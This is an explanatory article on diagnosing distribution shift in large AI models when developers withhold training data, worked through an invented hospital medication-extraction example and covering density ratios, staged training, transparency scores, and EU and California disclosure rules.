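# Undisclosed training data and the diagnosis of distribution shift in large AI models

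## What distribution shift is and why diagnosing it needs the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Training fits a model to regularities in its examples, which may not hold for other kinds of input. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and handle more variety than older systems did, but they still have limits. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that their performance can degrade abruptly when the text moves to a different language or to highly specialised jargon. Such a drop is easy to miss because, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) pointed out in *Failing Loudly*, machine-learning systems tend to fail silently when they receive unexpected input.

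A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the one that uses it. To check whether a model is working on familiar material, the textbook method is for the deployer to compare its own inputs with a sample of the training data. Developers of most large models publish neither such a sample nor the make-up of the full training corpus. How much this hinders diagnosis depends on the kind of shift.

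### Three ways for discharge letters to change

Suppose a health service uses a closed model, one that it can query but not inspect, to extract from each hospital discharge letter the medicines the patient should take at home. Some letters are in English and some in Portuguese. A pharmacist reads each letter to determine the correct list, and an extraction counts as accurate only if it matches that list completely. The health service and its numbers are invented, but the task is realistic enough. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, a system working on clinical reports in several languages reached 89% accuracy overall but only 77% on patient-specific questions, and the researchers reported difficulties with reporting conventions that differ across hospitals and countries.

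Here, x is a letter and y is its correct medication list. The training distribution, P, is the mix of material the model learned from, treated as a source of random examples. The deployment distribution, Q, is the mix the model receives in use. The terms p(x) and q(x) are how common a kind of letter is under P and Q, and p(y|x) is how often y is the right answer to x. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, whether in the letters, in the right answers to them, or in both.

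In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer to a given input stays the same: p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y|x) = q(y|x). Suppose the health service takes over several hospitals that write in Portuguese. Its mix of letters changes, but the correct medication list for any given letter stays the same.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer, or label, occurs, while the inputs that go with a given label look the same as before: p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x|y) = q(x|y). For example, more patients go home with antibiotics in winter, but a letter that prescribes amoxicillin reads the same as it did in July. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a similar medical case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and in January the detector flags 5% of patients. The disease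 has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so that p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). The health service used to leave "take as needed" painkillers off the list and now wants them on it. The letters are the same, but a model that follows the old rule now gets many of them wrong. Comparing the training letters with the new ones could not reveal this, however complete the training sample, because only the right answers have changed.

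A deployer that sees only unlabelled inputs cannot always tell these cases apart, and the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong correction. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs. During an epidemic more patients cough, which looks like covariate shift. But the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia has also risen, so a correction that assumes covariate shift would keep that probability at its old value and undercount pneumonia cases. Lipton and colleagues state that, even with labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, detecting and correcting a shift is impossible without some assumption about how the data change. The health service has less information than that because it has no training data.

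### The density ratio

Now suppose that the developer's training data contained discharge letters, nine in ten of them in English, and that for each language the model is as accurate in deployment as it is on data resembling its training data.

| Language | Share in training | Share in deployment | Accuracy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 40% | 95% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 10% | 60% | 70% | 6 |

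Expected accuracy is 92.5% on letters with the training mix (0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 70%) and 80% on the letters the health service handles (0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70%). The model is the same and no individual letter has become harder, so the whole loss of 12.5 points comes from the change in mix.

The last column holds the density ratio, q(x)/p(x): how many times more common a kind of input is in deployment than in training. For English it is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, and for Portuguese 0.60/0.10, or 6. The ratio matters because it turns a score on one mix into a score on another. If each English letter in a training-like test set counts 0.44 times and each Portuguese letter six times, the average becomes 0.90 × 0.44 × 95% + 0.10 × 6 × 70%, which is 80% again. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the general proof, which takes one line. Let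 L(x) be the model's average error on inputs of kind x. Then

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x) = Σ q(x) · L(x).

The left side is an average over training data weighted by the density ratio, and the right side is the error in deployment. The two are equal because p(x) cancels. This step requires L(x) to be the same on both sides, which is true under covariate shift. For the letters, this means the 70% figure for Portuguese must still hold in deployment. If the newly acquired hospitals use their own abbreviations, it may not, and weighting by language alone will then give an answer that looks precise but is too high.

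Large ratios also reduce precision. A thousand letters with the training mix include about a hundred in Portuguese, and each of those now counts six times. By the usual formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the thousand letters give about as much precision as 265 drawn from the deployment mix. Kimura and Hino note that training with these weights is unbiased but numerically unstable when samples are small. They describe a remedy that raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which improves stability but introduces bias. With a power of one half, the weights become 2.4 for the Portuguese letters and 0.67 for the rest, and the weighted average is about 88%, eight points above the true value.

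This arithmetic requires the training shares. The health service can count its own letters and find that 60% are in Portuguese, but the ratio is 60 if Portuguese made up 1% of the training data and 2 if it made up 30%. The deployment letters would be identical in both cases. If the training data held no Portuguese, the ratio is undefined, and reweighting English letters cannot show how the model handles Portuguese ones.

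If the health service's pharmacists check enough letters in each language, they can measure the 95% and the 70% themselves and calculate the overall 80% without knowing anything about training. But they cannot carry over the developer's result without knowing P. Suppose the developer reports only an overall accuracy of 92.5% on data like its training data. That figure is consistent with the table above, in which case the service should expect 80%. It is also consistent with a training mix that is half Portuguese, with 95% accuracy in English and 90% in Portuguese, in which case the service should expect 92%. The undisclosed language shares are part of the information the service needs to tell these cases apart.

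Under label shift, the ratio is q(y)/p(y), which depends only on the answer. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains this under the name target shift. Unlabelled data doesn't show q(y) directly, so Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's outputs. Suppose a model reports whether a letter's medication list includes an antibiotic, and 10% of lists in the training data do. The model reports an antibiotic in 90% of the letters that prescribe one and wrongly reports one in 5% of the rest. In winter it reports antibiotics in 30.5% of letters. The true share s then satisfies 0.90s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.305, which gives s = 30%, so the ratio is 3 for letters with an antibiotic and 0.78 for letters without. The method works on a closed model because it needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, but it also needs labelled examples from P. The pharmacists could estimate the two error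 rates on their own letters, but the 10% is a property of the training data.

### What a test for shift has to compare

Often the deployer only wants to know whether the two distributions differ at all, rather than the size of a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is p(x) = q(x). Whatever statistic the analyst chooses, the test needs a representative sample from each distribution. The health service has thousands of letters from Q but none from P.

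The test compares whole collections, so even with both samples it cannot settle whether one particular letter is unusual. A significant difference also does not mean that anything is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues stress that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. For example, a sensitive test would detect a new letterhead on every document, but the extracted lists might be unaffected.

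### One model, several training distributions

The formulas above have a single P, but a large language model has several because its developer trains it in stages, each with its own data and mixture weights (the share drawn from each source, language or subject). The K2 Team, which published the data and code behind a family of open models, describes these stages in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team pretrained its largest model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, changing the mix partway through. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens weighted towards long documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work. After that, it used reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that an automatic checker scores as successful, in five separate domains, and finished with supervised fine-tuning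 on demonstrations.

No single figure gives the Portuguese share of the training data. Multilingual text made up roughly 7% of K2-Horizon's pretraining mix. The team had prepared 1,855 billion multilingual tokens, of which 43 billion were Portuguese, but that is a count of the text available for mixing, not the text used in training. Later stages had their own multilingual data, in other proportions. The right answers also differ between stages. In pretraining, the right answer to a passage is its next token, so the frequency of correct medication lists is meaningful only for stages that pair an instruction with a response.

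A language can be plentiful in one stage of training and missing from another, and its absence measurably lowers accuracy. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models that had only been pretrained, using 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks, 220 runs in all. Compared with fine-tuning on English alone, adding the language of the test raised accuracy by a median of 9.27% in calling a software interface correctly and 8.4% in mathematics. Adding some other language raised it by 3.38% and 1.6% respectively, so some of the benefit carries over between languages. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and Portuguese was not among the languages, so the figures do not transfer directly to the discharge letters. But the interface task resembles medication extraction in that the output must match a required structure exactly.

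K2-Horizon also provides an example unrelated to language. The team had generated 2.3 million records of an agent solving programming tasks, all with the code in a folder named /workspace. When the code was elsewhere in later evaluations, the model still looked for /workspace. Tasks that did not state the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The programming tasks themselves were varied, so a comparison by subject or programming language would not have revealed the problem. The team could identify the cause because it had the records, and from the fourth stage of mid-training it used versions with varied folders. Without the records, a deployer would have seen only that the model did worse on the deployer's machines than on the developer's.

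Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define out-of-distribution inputs by stage. Each stage k has its own data distribution, and an input is out-of-distribution for that stage if it is unlikely under that distribution in some specified sense, such as having a probability below a threshold set for the stage. It is out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if this holds for at least one stage that is operationally relevant to the task. In their example, a coding instruction in an unusual format can be familiar from pretraining but not from fine-tuning. The model then fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge, and fixing this requires a different remedy than missing knowledge would. The health service could have the same problem if the model had been pretrained on a lot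 of medical Portuguese but fine-tuned for extraction only on English documents.

Whoever applies the definition must decide which stages are relevant and what "unlikely" means. Defining "unlikely" is hard for text because almost any full letter is unique, so its exact probability is tiny even when it is ordinary. The analyst has to choose a coarser description, such as language, specialty or layout. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) observes that "out-of-distribution" is less clear-cut for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because a natural distributional model of language is difficult to define. Some researchers avoid the problem by making the training data themselves, which nobody can do for a commercial model that has already been trained. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, used a model trained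 from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so the researchers could treat the typos they added as foreign to it.

How far a deployer can apply the definition depends on how much of each stage's data it can see. Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of observability. A training distribution is fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. With full observability, the health service could run a two-sample test and estimate density ratios for any feature of its letters. With partial observability, it might be able to calculate the ratio for language from a published table of shares, but not for layout or specialty. Wang and colleagues write that pretraining data is frequently only partially observable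 or unobservable, especially for proprietary models.

A disclosure grade applies to one training stage, and sometimes to only part of a stage, so "open" and "closed" are rough labels. The K2 Team released most of its pretraining data but does not redistribute the multilingual part. For Portuguese, it gives a token count and names the public datasets it used, from which an outsider could assemble a close copy.

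The health service therefore starts by reading what the developer has published about each stage of training, since a single table of language shares can replace much guesswork. It then decides which kind of resemblance to the training data matters for medication lists, because a letter may be close to that data in language but far from it in layout, and not every difference leads to errors. Once it has decided, it can measure that resemblance, usually against an open dataset that stands in for the undisclosed one. Where the open dataset lacks the needed information, the model's behaviour may allow some inference about what it was trained on. Once letters are being processed, the service monitors them and the extracted lists for change. If accuracy falls, it looks for the cause, which may be a new rule about painkillers rather than the Portuguese. It can then put its remaining questions to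 the developer in specific terms, such as how many of the fine-tuning examples that asked for structured extraction were in Portuguese.

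## What developers and the law make public about training data

Before measuring anything, the health service can read what the developer has published about its training data. It would have learned a good deal this way about an early large model such as GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on that model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave the size of each source and its share of training. The third column below adds each source's share of the available text.

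| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered (web pages) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% |

The last two columns differ because OpenAI drew more often on the sources it considered better. Wikipedia supplied 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the training examples. Developers choose these mixture weights, so nobody can work them out from the sizes of the sources alone. English made up 93% of the words, according to the paper, leaving 7% for all other languages combined. If the health service had used GPT-3, it could have concluded that the density ratio for Portuguese was at least 60/7, or about 8.6.

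OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretraining data as a mix of publicly available and licensed material. OpenAI withheld further details, citing competition and safety.

### What companies disclosed in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public about their flagship models, giving one point for each of 100 indicators met. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

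The drop from 58 overstates how much less companies disclosed. The team wrote 55 new indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and reworked the rest, often making them stricter. For instance, it split a single indicator on data sources into two, one on the languages in the data and one on its subject areas. The set of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joining in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the other nine companies averaged about 49. Still, seven of those nine scored lower than the year before, and some had plainly stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

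The total score matters less to the health service than a handful of indicators about data.

| What the company discloses | Companies that met the indicator, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer) |
| Shares of each language | IBM, possibly Writer |
| Shares of each subject area | IBM, possibly Writer |
| Access to the data for a third party | IBM, possibly Writer |
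| Enough detail to replicate the data | IBM, possibly Writer |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 (IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and test examples | 0 |

Writer is marked "possibly" because it met two of the five indicators on the properties of the data. One was size, so the other must be one of the four listed below it. So at most two of the 13 companies published the language shares needed to calculate a density ratio for Portuguese. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic met none of the five indicators.

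The last row covers train-test overlap, also called contamination, which is the presence of evaluation examples in the training data. Overlap can raise a model's score, and without a measure of it, an outsider cannot tell by how much. This affects how far the service can trust a developer's published test results.

Companies disclosed somewhat more about how they acquire data, which the index covers with 12 indicators. IBM met all 12 and AI21 Labs met 11, but Google met 4, Anthropic 3 and OpenAI 1. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none. A company can meet many of these indicators without giving any proportions, as AI21 Labs did. It met none of the five indicators on the data's properties.

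Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose much about its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed, but of the five properties, the companies disclosed only the size. Disclosure seems to depend more on the customers a company serves. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) earned on average about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing data, computing power and other inputs. IBM received full marks for data, which shows that a commercial developer can publish this information if it chooses to. The scores apply to models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so a deployer of a newer model has to check that model's own documents.

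### The European Union's public summary

Some of this disclosure is now compulsory. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but the Commission also expects it to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of the training data.

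The summary must cover all stages of training, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning, but the developer reports them together. The health service could not tell from the required fields alone whether Portuguese appeared in pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

The developer starts the form by naming the exact version of the model. If the developer built it by modifying another model already on the EU market, they also name that model and link to its summary, where one exists. The new summary then covers only the data used for the modification, so the health service may have to follow the links back to the original model to learn about pretraining.

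The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000. K2-Horizon's largest model, pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, would belong in the top box, as would a model trained on three times as much. The figure refers to data after cleaning but before training, so it doesn't reflect how often the developer repeats each source. Next to the box, the developer describes the types of content in general terms, such as scientific text, official documents or source code. "Scientific and medical text" would be an accurate description whether the corpus contained a million discharge letters or none.

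The developer gives the month and year in which it last collected data, and says whether it continues to train the model on new material. If collection ended in March 2025 and training did not continue, a brand name that first appeared in June 2025 was not in the training data, and the pharmacists should check letters containing it separately. But a medicine that has been on sale since 2019 may still have been rare in the data, or missing from it.

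The developer next describes the languages covered, with particular attention to the official languages of the EU, including Portuguese. If the developer lists Portuguese, the service knows that the language's share of training was above zero, so a density ratio for it exists, but the service does not learn its value. The difference between European and Brazilian Portuguese would belong in a neighbouring field for regional and other characteristics, which the developer completes only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide.

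The most useful entries for diagnosis are probably the names of large public datasets. A dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for its modality (text, images, audio or video). The developer names each one and links to it, so the health service can download it, count the Portuguese documents and search for clinical ones. These counts may not match the data the model was trained on, because a developer that used only part of a dataset has to give only its general approach to selecting that part on the form. The 3% threshold is also relative to public data alone, so if public datasets supplied a tenth of the training text, one that made up just over 0.3% of the total would count as large.

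Developers have to disclose much less about private data. For datasets licensed commercially from rights holders, the developer states only that such licences exist and which modalities they cover. The European Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the data because they signed the agreements, but deployers still don't learn what the data contains beyond its modality. Real discharge letters are confidential, so a developer that trained on them probably obtained them privately. If it licensed a million of them, the required fields might show only a tick beside "Text". For private datasets obtained in other ways, the developer lists the main ones that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms, including their languages.

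For web pages it collected itself, the developer names its crawlers, gives the collection period and describes the kinds of website, including their geography and languages. It also lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A Portuguese health ministry's website on that list would be good evidence of official medical Portuguese in the training data. Its absence would be weak evidence that such text is missing, because the list can omit 90% of domains. Counting the .pt domains would not show what share of the text is Portuguese, because the developer does not have to state how much came from each domain and many .com sites are in Portuguese. A collection of pages compiled by a third party, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, counts as a public dataset, so the developer does not have to list the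 domains in it.

The developer answers yes or no on whether it trained on user data from people's exchanges with its models, and on whether it trained on user data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. If it trained on exchanges with its models, the training data is more likely to include material resembling the service's letters, since other hospitals may use the same model. The developer's answer does not include the languages, subjects or amount of those exchanges.

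Another yes-or-no question covers synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model generated. The developer names the generating models that are on the market and links to their summaries where available, so the service can check those too. But the entry would not reveal a peculiarity in the generated examples. The K2 Team's programming records could appear here as "text" and the name of a model, which would give a deployer no reason to suspect the shared /workspace folder.

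A final category covers everything else, including examples that people wrote or labelled for the developer. Examples of medication extraction could fall into this category, but its narrative description might not mention them.

The rest of the form covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. It explicitly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable, though such selection can change the training distribution considerably. For example, a quality filter that discarded short, heavily abbreviated documents might remove most clinical notes, and the developer would not have to report it on this form.

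### Why the summary does not give a density ratio

Paragraph 22 of the notice states that developers need not disclose the exact mix and composition of their data sources. The European Commission requires only a broad size range for each modality, totaled across all sources, and presents this as a balance between transparency and protecting trade secrets.

Diagnosing shift depends on each language's share of the training mix, which the summaries omit. Suppose two developers both tick "over 10 trillion tokens", list Portuguese among 30 languages and name the same public datasets. Their summaries could be identical even if Portuguese makes up 0.3% of the first developer's training mix and 10% of the second's. At the health service, where 60% of letters are in Portuguese, the density ratio for Portuguese would be 200 for the first model and 6 for the second.

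In general, if p is the share of Portuguese in training, the ratio is 0.60/p. The language field shows that p is greater than zero, and the presence of other languages means that it is less than one, so the ratio could be any number above 0.6. Replacing the three boxes with an exact token count would not narrow this range, because the count would give the total but not the Portuguese part. Even a token count for each language would leave the developer's sampling weights unknown, as GPT-3's Wikipedia figures illustrate.

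A completed summary would fit both of the training mixes compared earlier, so the service still cannot work out its own accuracy from the developer's.

A two-sample test is little more useful, because the summary contains no examples. The named public datasets do contain some, but they are only part of the training data, and the developer may have filtered them, repeated them or mixed them with private data. A test against them would show only whether the letters differ from those datasets, not from the training data as a whole.

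The service can use a summary to decide what to check first. If Portuguese is not among the 20 languages the developer lists, the pharmacists have a reason to check more Portuguese letters before relying on the model. If data collection ended two years ago, they can start with medicines introduced since then.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve items for the summary to cover, and it applies to systems released since the start of 2022. xAI has challenged the law in court.

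Four of them describe the content: the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how many data points they contain, and what types of data points these are. If the developer named a hospital network or a clinical archive as a source, the health service could tell that the training data included medical records, but it couldn't tell this from an entry such as "publicly available internet data". The description of purpose might mention document extraction. The number of data points can be a general range, which leaves the same problem as the EU's boxes. For labelled datasets, the type of data point means the type of label, so this entry could reveal a dataset of letters with their medicines marked. The EU form has no equivalent field.

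Another four items concern legal status: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. These items help very little with diagnosis. For example, a developer could answer yes on personal information if the data included a million patient records or just an ordinary crawl of the web.

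The remaining four cover processing, collection dates, dates of first use and synthetic data. The developer must state whether it cleaned or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. This is broader than the EU's section on processing and could reveal a filter that removed text in languages other than English. The collection period has the same one-sided value as the EU's latest date. The date on which the developer first used a dataset is weak evidence of the training stage, because data first used shortly before release is more likely to belong to fine-tuning than to early pretraining. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data, but it does not have to name the model that generated it.

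The twelve items in California's documentation do not include language or the share of training drawn from each dataset. A developer could answer every item fully without mentioning Portuguese, so readers can't calculate a density ratio from this documentation either. It adds to the EU summary mainly by covering labels, owners and processing.

### Who has published a summary

The EU obligation to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. If the health service uses one of these older models, the lack of a summary is not yet a breach. A developer that continues to train a model on additional data must update the summary every six months if the data changes its content, or sooner if the change is material.

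Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They used search engines and AI search tools and went through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found nothing from any of them, although many major developers had released updated models since the template came out. After widening the search, they found four summaries:

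- SmolLM3-3B, from the AI platform Hugging Face
- the Apertus models, from the Swiss AI Initiative
- Bielik v3 11B Instruct, from the Polish project SpeakLeash
- Bria 3.2, from Bria AI

They counted a fifth document, a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, because its structure resembled the template, though Microsoft did not label it a public summary.

The researchers then marked all five against 242 criteria, with one person scoring and another checking. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and 97% for usefulness (whether readers could find and understand it). Microsoft's document received 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

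A summary can score high on this scale without being informative about distribution shift, because the marks reflect how well the developer completed the form, and the form leaves out the data mix. Bria AI's summary received 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, although the company trained its model only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little.

In its summary for Bielik, SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that the data centred on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. This would help a deployer working with Polish official documents. But Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so readers had no summary to consult about the base model's pretraining. Hugging Face developed SmolLM3-3B from an earlier model, but its summary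 likewise gave no details of that model.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also request corrective measures. Enforcement should increase the number of training-data summaries, but it cannot make them more detailed than the template requires. The office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, not whether particular works were in the training data.

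Even when a summary exists, a deployer may also have to search for it. Developers must publish it on their official website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it, but Blankvoort and colleagues found no common location. Bria AI linked to a PDF on Google Drive from a compliance page, and Microsoft put its file in the model's repository. The health service should check the legal pages, the repository and the technical report before it concludes that there is no summary. If it finds one, it should confirm that the summary covers the version of the model it uses.

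Assuming that the developer has completed both the EU form and the California documentation, the health service would be in this position:

| Question about the training data | What the documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did it include Portuguese? | The EU summary describes the languages covered | The share of Portuguese, and so the density ratio |
| Was the Portuguese European or Brazilian? | Possibly, if the developer describes regional characteristics | The proportion of each |
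| Did it include discharge letters? | A named clinical dataset, source or owner would suggest so | Whether licensed data contained any, and how many |
| Did it include letters laid out like the service's own? | Only what the service can find in named public datasets | The layouts in private data, and how common each was |
| Did fine-tuning include medication extraction? | Possibly, through California's item on labels or the EU's narrative fields | The number of examples, and how many were in Portuguese |
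| Could it include a newly launched medicine? | The latest collection date can rule this out | How often older medicines appeared |
| Did it include other users' inputs? | Yes or no, in the EU summary | Whether any came from hospitals |
| Did another AI model write part of it? | Yes or no, and in the EU summary often the model's name | Peculiarities of the generated examples |
| Did it include the developer's test examples? | Neither document has a field for this | Whether published scores are inflated |

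## Whether distance from the training data predicts errors

The published documents do not give the proportions the health service needs, so it would have to estimate how far its letters are from the training data. That is worth doing only if the model does worse on kinds of letter that were rare or absent in training. Researchers have checked for this relationship between distance and errors in models with public training data. Some compared a model's accuracy with how often a term or concept occurs in the data. Others changed the data, trained a new model and measured the difference.

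### Frequency and accuracy

Arithmetic makes a good test because the procedure for multiplying two numbers is the same whether the numbers are common or rare. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J and GPT-Neo, open models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They also counted how often each number occurs in the Pile. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent 10% of numbers than for the least frequent 10%.

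Errors can depend on how probable the correct answer is, as well as on how familiar the question is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next token would do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One such task was decoding a message written in a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a high-probability sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. "Probable" here means probable in ordinary English, not frequent in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It scored much higher but still did better on probable outputs. Copying an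 unusual dose from a discharge letter is a comparable task, because a more common dose would be more probable text.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that learn from images and captions. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five public datasets and tested 34 models. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The pattern persisted when they controlled for how closely individual training images resembled the test images.

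If accuracy on letters followed the same curve, the service could judge the risk from a rough estimate of the Portuguese share. If two models had equally large training sets, with 0.3% Portuguese in one and 10% in the other, they would be about 1.5 tenfold steps apart. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would be off by only about 0.3 of a step. Reweighting a test score would still require the ratio itself.

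Studies that count how often terms appear in a corpus cannot show that rarity causes the errors, because rare terms may differ from common ones in other ways. If the pharmacists checked 400 letters and found more errors in those that mention a medicine that is rare in a public corpus, something else about those medicines could be the cause.

| Letters | Portuguese | English | Wrong lists | Error rate |
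|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a rare medicine | 160 | 40 | 50 | 25% |
| Without one | 80 | 120 | 30 | 15% |

In both rows, the model gets 30% of the Portuguese letters and 5% of the English ones wrong. The error rate is ten points higher in the first row, where the medicines are rare, only because more of those letters are in Portuguese. Once the language is known, knowing how rare the medicines are doesn't help predict errors.

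Newer studies of models with public training data have found further links of this kind. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in a fully public pretraining corpus, then asked language models to judge their popularity. The judgements followed the counts more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views, especially when a model compared two entities at a time. The study did not measure errors, but a model may treat a medicine as common because it appeared often in the training data, even if doctors in the service's region now rarely prescribe it.

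In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied a task closer to the health service's. They tested eight models whose training data is public on passages that people had edited over the years, using questions that the edited passages still answered. On one set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was over 30% lower for the passages least similar to the version in the pretraining data than for the most similar ones. Some of that difference may come from train-test overlap, because a model that had memorised the original passage would have an advantage on close copies of it even if the less similar versions were no harder to read.

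### Changing the data and retraining

The first large retraining studies concerned CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP loses much less accuracy than earlier image classifiers when the test images change from ordinary photographs to sketches, for example. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five explanations: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the training objective. They trained models that differed in one factor at a time. A more diverse training distribution accounted for most of the advantage, and the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

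This left open which feature of the distribution helped. CLIP's training data may simply have included images very like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* From LAION, a public collection of captioned images, they removed the images closest to each test set, until the remainder was no more similar to the tests than the older classifiers' training set was. A CLIP model trained on the remainder did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy stayed high. They also removed images unlike the tests, and found that a model trained on a quarter of LAION could match one trained on the full collection.

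In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. Its accuracy on renditions fell considerably. The earlier experiment had removed only the closest matches, so plenty of other sketches remained. For the health service, this would mean that how closely a letter resembles its nearest match in the training data matters less than whether that data contained clinical letters in any quantity.

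Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained language models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public web corpora, using the same recipe each time. For each corpus and benchmark, they calculated a word-level cross-entropy, which is lower when the words common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. Across ten benchmarks, models trained on corpora with lower cross-entropy had higher accuracy. This held even for C4, which is older and less well regarded than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. C4's vocabulary was closer to that of HellaSwag, which asks how everyday scenes continue, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and models trained on C4 scored higher on both.

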